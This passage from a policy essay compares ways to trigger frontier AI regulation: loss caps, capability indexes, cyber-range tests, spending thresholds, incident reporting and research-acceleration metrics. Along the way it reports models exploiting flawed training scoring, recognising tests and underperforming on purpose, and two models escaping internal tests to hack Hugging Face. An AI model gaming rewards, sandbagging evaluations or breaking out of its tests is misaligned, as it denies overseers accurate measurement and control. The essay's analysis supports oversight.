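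The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks. If even one task has a loophole in its scoring, heavy training can teach the model to exploit it. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to such faulty tasks.

Kaplan's evidence includes an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The audit compares stronger and weaker pretrained models but doesn't compare lighter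 and heavier reinforcement learning, so it tests only half of the argument.

Another risk is that monitors will have less to read. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too.

Larsen and colleagues still think a cap on loss would be better than no cap. They worry most about what would happen when the cap ended, because companies would keep discovering better methods while it was in force. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then make up the lost progress very quickly.

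Neither side in this exchange defends training compute as the measure. Kaplan thinks loss reflects capability much better than compute does, and expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run.

### A capability index

Kaplan wants developers to track an index score as well, measured after post-training so that it includes the gains from reinforcement learning that loss leaves out. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses Ho and colleagues' method, but on a new scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

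A point on this scale doesn't correspond to any particular task. On the old scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.97. On the new one, they score 150 and about 134, so one old unit equals roughly 23 points. Ten times the compute added about 0.39 old units, or about 9 points. Epoch AI estimates frontier progress at 16.6 points a year, so 9 points is about six and a half months of progress.

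The same gain in capability points can raise scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and every 5 additional points of capability double a model's odds of answering correctly. A model at 150 would score 50%, one at 155 would score 67%, and one at 170 would score 94%.

A threshold set in points on a capability index would, unlike a compute threshold, keep marking the same level of ability as training methods improved. If 160 points marked a worrying level this year, a model that reached 160 next year with a tenth of the compute would still be covered. Regulators could also define the threshold relative to the best model. The EU's AI Act describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models', and an index would give the European Commission a way to measure that. A rule covering every model within 9 points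 of the leader would include models up to about six and a half months behind.

The scores are imprecise, however. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0, and Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Under a legal threshold of 155, both models would be exempt on their central estimates, though the true score of either could plausibly be above it. Some older models have even wider ranges. Epoch AI puts the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash between 124.3 and 136.9, a gap equal to about nine months of progress. Training compute is less uncertain, because a developer knows fairly accurately how much it used.

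Scores also depend on who calculates them. Anthropic's in-house index gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 174.6, while Epoch AI gives it 164. One likely reason is that Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal setup. It tests OpenAI's models in publicly available setups, so its comparison favours Claude. A law would have to name one version of the index, choose who runs it and specify the software. Because the method estimates all the models and benchmarks together, a model's score can also change when other models get new results or a benchmark is added, even if the model itself has not changed.

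An overall score can hide differences in the ability a regulator cares about. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores from Epoch AI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A threshold of 165 on the overall index would have covered GPT-6 Astra but exempted Fable 5.1, despite its higher software score.

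### Tests of dangerous abilities

A capability trigger avoids the averaging because it applies when a model is shown to have a specified ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies have written most of the existing triggers. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve.

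The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI had to have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create entirely new ways of causing severe harm, and needed safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model was Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

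Two of OpenAI's models reached that level in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range, Zero Energy, which is the hardest AISI has built and was designed in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In many such tests, the designers plant a weakness for the model to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find ways in that nobody had intended.

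GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault stopped its last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical for cybersecurity.

GPT-6 Astra scored only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, a gap about half the width of the range Epoch AI gives for GPT-5.2. Yet Astra succeeded on every attempt at the task and Sol on none. Regulators relying on an index could have treated the two models alike.

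Zero Energy is still only a stand-in for the framework's definition, which concerns many real systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version. But switching them off was the right choice for measuring capability, because a model that refuses to attack a network can look like one that doesn't know how.

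The case also shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier range, a small and weakly defended network. AISI expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer" than it did, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Now that two models succeed every time, the range can't show whether the next one is more dangerous. METR has the same problem with abilities relevant to AI research, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as increasingly hard to measure.

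A capability trigger written by a company has another weakness because the company sets the levels, runs most of the tests and can revise the framework. AISI's test gave outsiders some independent evidence, but AISI published the result after both models were on the market.

### When a model fails a test

A successful attack in testing proves that a model has the ability, but a failed one may only mean that the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Changing the software around a model can triple its score, as OpenAI's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games showed.

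Chance alone can also hide a dangerous ability when there are few runs. Suppose a model can break into a network 5% of the time. The probability that it fails 12 runs in a row is:

0.95^12 ≈ 54%

If a model succeeded in 5% of runs, testers who ran it only a few times would probably see no success. An attacker who ran it 50 times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, so 50 runs at that price would cost $8,400.

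A model can also perform below its ability on a test. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning the models on a few good examples often restored the full ability, and sometimes other hidden abilities too. Reinforcement learning often worked when no examples were available.

These results suggest that regulators should require fine-tuning before accepting that a model lacks an ability. However, the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves, and a model that learned to withhold abilities on its own might respond differently to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also requires good examples or a way to grade attempts, which are hard to supply for a task that no human expert can do.

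In a later exercise, AISI and other researchers had one team build models that deliberately underperformed and another team try to identify them. Studying the models' answers was not a reliable way to do this. Fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement after training didn't prove that a model had deliberately underperformed. That uncertainty matters less for a capability trigger than for judging a model's honesty, because if a small amount of fine-tuning produces a dangerous ability, someone who steals the model can do the same.

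A model that recognises a test can more easily withhold its abilities. In experiments, models given a mixture of test questions and records of real use could tell the two apart much better than chance. In other experiments, some models did worse on purpose after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability or restrict the model. The researchers had usually supplied that information, so the results show that models can do this but not how often they do. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

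A rule can reduce the damage by requiring the developer to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. An unclear result under such a rule leads to more safeguards, which it would not do if the rule required proof that the model had the ability. But a developer that tests half-heartedly could still claim to have ruled the ability out, so a regulator would also have to judge how hard the testers tried.

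### How the measures compare with compute

| Measure | When it is known | Cost | What outsiders need to check it | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimated before training | Very low | Records of chip use | Gain ability from uncounted work |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast before training, measured during it | Low | The pretrained model and a shared test text | Make the model predict text worse |
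| Capability index | After post-training | Moderate | The finished model and an agreed setup | Use a weak setup |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Mostly after post-training | High | The model without safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it | Make little effort to draw the ability out |

Compute's clearest advantage is timing, because developers can estimate it before they train a model. Loss is nearly as good because they can forecast it. An index score or a cyber-range result usually comes after the model exists, which may be too late if the danger begins inside the company. The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing when they did it.

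Most of the cost of direct tests comes from designing them. At the median price, 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, which is little compared with a $14 million training run. But building a realistic network and interpreting the results takes specialists, who have to start again once models can solve the test. Biology tests cost even more, because the most convincing evidence comes from watching people try to do laboratory work with a model's help. Regulators could not do all this for hundreds of models a year, so they would need a cheaper way to decide which ones to test.

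Outsiders can check compute without access to the model. The other measures require access, and those that measure danger more directly require more of it. Anyone can run benchmarks on a released model, but companies may keep their most capable models internal for months. In November, an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own index, seven points above the company's best released model. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Without such access, only the developer would know whether an unreleased model had reached a capability trigger.

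Some measures are easier to game than others. Cutting compute tends to weaken a model, while raising the loss artificially has almost no downside. Kaplan argues that an index is safer than loss because a company would have to make its product worse, or lie, to get a lower score. The argument is good for models on sale, because customers compare published scores, but weaker for internal models, which have no customers. It hardly applies to tests of dangerous abilities, since few customers would choose a model for its skill at making weapons, and a company loses no sales if its model does badly on them.

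Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, used compute to determine when to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the test results to determine which protections it needed. It required new tests whenever "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The three-month rule was a useful backstop for gains from post-training.

Kaplan's proposal uses loss as the early warning instead. Developers would then track a capability index, the results of tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan would combine these measures with an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A company would wait for a period after finishing a new model before using it for AI research, so that testers could examine it before it helped build the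 next one.

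## Could rules attach to companies, uses or harms instead?

Compute, pretraining loss, index scores and tests of dangerous abilities all describe a model. A law could instead attach duties to the company that builds the model, the way people use it, or the harm it does. California's revenue test already does this in part, as does the European Commission's power to designate models below its compute threshold.

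### Rules on developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models would count, so a company could spend any amount on speech recognition without being covered. They estimate that between five and ten American companies are building frontier systems.

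Some supporters of regulating companies argue mainly that a "model" is hard to define. Developers fine-tune, combine and scaffold existing models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define when a modified model counts as new. Under a company-based law, the developer would instead report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous behaviour in anything it was training, storing or running. A threshold based on company spending also avoids some questions about how to count compute. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. If a model continues to learn after release, its training total keeps growing.

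Some dangers come from the company as a whole. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together, each well below any compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates by size because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators instead approve medicines one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it goes on sale.

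The developer's accounts would show how much it spends on AI research, although someone would have to decide which salaries and chips count. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but regulators in other fields already treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry with so few large firms.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested just after vetoing California's first compute-threshold bill. They call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have fairly few employees, so a threshold based on company size could miss them and catch a huge manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI.

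That objection works against headcount or total revenue but not against AI research spending, which separates Anthropic from the manufacturer. Their other example, DeepSeek, is harder to answer. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 would cost:

2.8 million × $2 = $5.6 million

A developer could afford more than 170 such runs before reaching $1 billion. Staff and failed experiments add a lot to the cost, but a company spending well below that threshold can still build a very capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, their law would still be necessary but might no longer be adequate. They say they have no very good answer for what it would leave uncovered.

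### Designation by a regulator

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the European Commission should consider when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. Some criteria describe the model itself, such as its parameters and benchmark results. The list also includes the estimated cost and energy use of training and the model's reach. Having 10,000 registered business users is one sign of a high impact on the market. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical thresholds miss.

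A judgement of this kind has no numerical limit that a developer could design a model to stay just under, as Nvidia did with its chips. But the regulator first has to learn that the model deserves attention. A developer below the compute threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission that its model may pose systemic risk, so the warning would have to come from published test results, customers or the panel. That could work for a model on sale but would probably fail for one that a company uses only internally. Bommasani and colleagues describe another problem with late designation. If a developer learns that a rule applies to its model only after the model is finished, it is too late to require care in choosing the training data.

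The United States went further in 2026 by restricting models without publishing any numerical test. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

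In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". In early November The Information reported that officials would not disclose how the administration's AI testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Officials with this much freedom can stop a dangerous model whatever its compute, including the kind that California's threshold missed. But nobody outside the government can tell how often they are wrong. Researchers can't check whether the withdrawn models were more dangerous than others that the government allowed, and a company can't find out whether officials treated its competitor the same way. A published threshold at least lets researchers argue about which models it should have caught.

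The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and to update it regularly. This approach falls between a fixed number and open discretion. The criteria could change, but they would be public before officials applied them.

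### Numbers of users and kinds of use

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar user threshold for AI would suit failures that do damage because so many people depend on the same system. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of hidden instructions on a web page that trick AI agents into revealing private information. Such an attack could affect a great many businesses at once, even if the model could never help anyone build a weapon.

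User numbers are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, since a single customer can attack a network. They also don't cover models with no customers yet, such as the ones that escaped from OpenAI's tests and hacked Hugging Face. The developer of a downloadable model often doesn't know how many people use it, while a company running a service does.

Another approach is to regulate how people use AI. Colorado, Illinois and California have rules on automated decisions that apply to the use of a system rather than its development, mainly to prevent discrimination and protect privacy. The employer or bank using the system knows most about how the decisions are made, so it makes sense to give it those duties.

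Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the same approach would work badly for the dangers of frontier models. If a model learned during training to deceive people, the businesses using it would be unlikely to notice. Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or health care. On their reading, an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the post.

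Enforcement is difficult with so many users. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let organisations decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Widespread non-compliance followed. The people most likely to use a model for an attack would also not file an impact assessment.

### Duties that begin with an incident

An incident trigger applies when something goes wrong, so regulators don't have to predict which models are dangerous, and they can learn about harms that nobody had thought to list. Developers hold much of the evidence, but users and victims may notice an incident first. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Some systems in other fields make it easier to come forward, such as NASA's, which collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the Federal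 Aviation Administration.

They also advise starting with a narrow definition of an incident, because a broad one can overwhelm regulators with minor reports, and widening it after regular reviews. But a narrow definition can miss important incidents. California's law, for example, did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack. The state agency that reviewed the law in November then recommended wider reporting, which is roughly the process Bommasani and colleagues had in mind. According to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, California still has to decide how to sort and prioritise reports, among other things.

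Reporting systems miss a lot even when the law requires reports. Some evidence suggests that compliance is low when reporting vaccine reactions is compulsory. Reading the reports also takes staff. Estimates put the cost of a compulsory system for American cyber incidents at billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits are probably much larger.

Waiting for an incident is reasonable when the first ones are likely to be small, but it is a bad way to find a model whose first misuse could kill thousands of people. Near misses are a more useful trigger. A model that breaks out of a test without hurting anyone has still shown an important ability, and a law could require new tests of that model regardless of its training compute.

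### Measures of what happens inside a company

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed another set of company-level measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reported the headline figure for the first measure.

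A compute threshold would give no warning if AI sped up a company's research while its training runs stayed the same size. Public benchmarks don't help much either because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, they measure what models can do but not how much those models speed up the development of the next ones.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of it to help from AI. But the speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times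 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger based on this kind of measure. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. An estimate that could be anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 would not be enough for a regulator to determine whether the threshold had been met.

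The cause is disputed too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Progress doubles if labour and compute both double, but rises only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, if labour doubles alone, because researchers have no extra chips to test their additional ideas on. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI will also buy more compute for experiments. After allowing for that, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, and concludes that regulators should restrict research compute. Research compute is a different quantity from the compute used in one model's training run.

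*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its research compute. The company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's invented example, 64% of the compute goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. The absolute amount matters as much as the share, because a company that cut the research share from 64% to 32% while doubling its total compute would be using as much compute for research as before.

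Sorting the jobs is the weak point, because many experiments improve both safety and capability. A company under pressure could also relabel its projects or move work to computers outside the reported total. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability research, since failing to count work that speeds up AI is worse than counting some that doesn't. Dean and Larsen think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

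The companies hold nearly all of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR takes no payment for its assessments (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but it still needed the company's permission to see the evidence. A law could require companies to give access, but that would still reveal little about a small developer that does no unusual research of its own and copies methods others have discovered.

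### Combining the triggers

Most of these triggers fail in different cases, so a law could use several. California applies its strictest duties only to companies that meet both its compute and revenue tests, so each test can only exempt more companies. If legislators are more worried about missing a dangerous model, they can apply the rules to any company that meets at least one test.

Bommasani and colleagues think compute is best suited to be an inexpensive first filter, which fits a two-stage design. In the first stage, a developer must test a model for dangerous abilities if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP, or if the developer spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the previous year. In the second, the developer's other duties depend on the results. If the tests rule out dangerous abilities, the developer only has to file the results. If they find a dangerous ability or can't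 rule one out, the developer must add safeguards, protect the parameters against theft and pay for an outside audit.

Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on AI research. It pretrains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 6 × 10^25. After post-training, the model breaks into a well-defended test network in 9 of 12 runs.

This model is not a frontier model under California's law. If the company has trained a larger one, it must publish a safety framework, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on this model. Under the two-stage design, the company must test the model because of how much it spent, and must then add safeguards and undergo an audit because of the test result. It would know from its budget, before training began, that it would have to test the model. It would have to do so before using the model internally,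 because a model can do damage before it goes on sale.

Now suppose a small company builds exactly the same model. At the earlier estimate of about $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, pretraining costs about $56 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. If they reach 10% of their peak speed instead of 40%, each operation costs four times as much:

(4 × $14 million) + (2 × $14 million × 4) = $168 million

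Even if staff and failed experiments double that, the company still spends far less than $1 billion. Its model also took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so nobody has to test it, even though it can break into the same networks.

| Rule | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| California's 10^26 FLOP | Duties only if it has trained a larger model | No duties |
| EU's 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | Presumption of systemic risk |
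| $1 billion in research spending | Duties | No duties |
| Incident reporting | Duties after an incident | Duties after an incident, if the law includes small companies |
| Two stages, 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion | Tests, then safeguards | No duties |
| Two stages, 10^25 FLOP or $1 billion | Tests, then safeguards | Tests, then safeguards |

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 closes this gap, as long as the law doesn't exempt small companies from the first stage. Anthropic's recommended threshold of 10^25 would exempt them, because it applies only to large developers. A public institute could keep the tests from being a heavy burden by spreading the cost of designing them across all developers. A regulator might also start with inexpensive tests and require laboratory studies only if the early results were worrying.

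The second stage is harder on a small company, which may not be able to afford strong protection against theft. It might have to delay release or let a larger company host the model. But that burden would fall only on companies whose models had shown a dangerous ability, or whose tests could not rule one out. An attacker can do as much harm with a small company's model as with a large company's.

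Even the lower threshold would miss a version that a small company used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to distill from the large company's model. Regulators could bring that version under the rules by designating it, or find it after an incident. They could also require the large company to test how much of the dangerous ability a distilled copy keeps, and to limit access to its own model's outputs if a copy keeps most of it.
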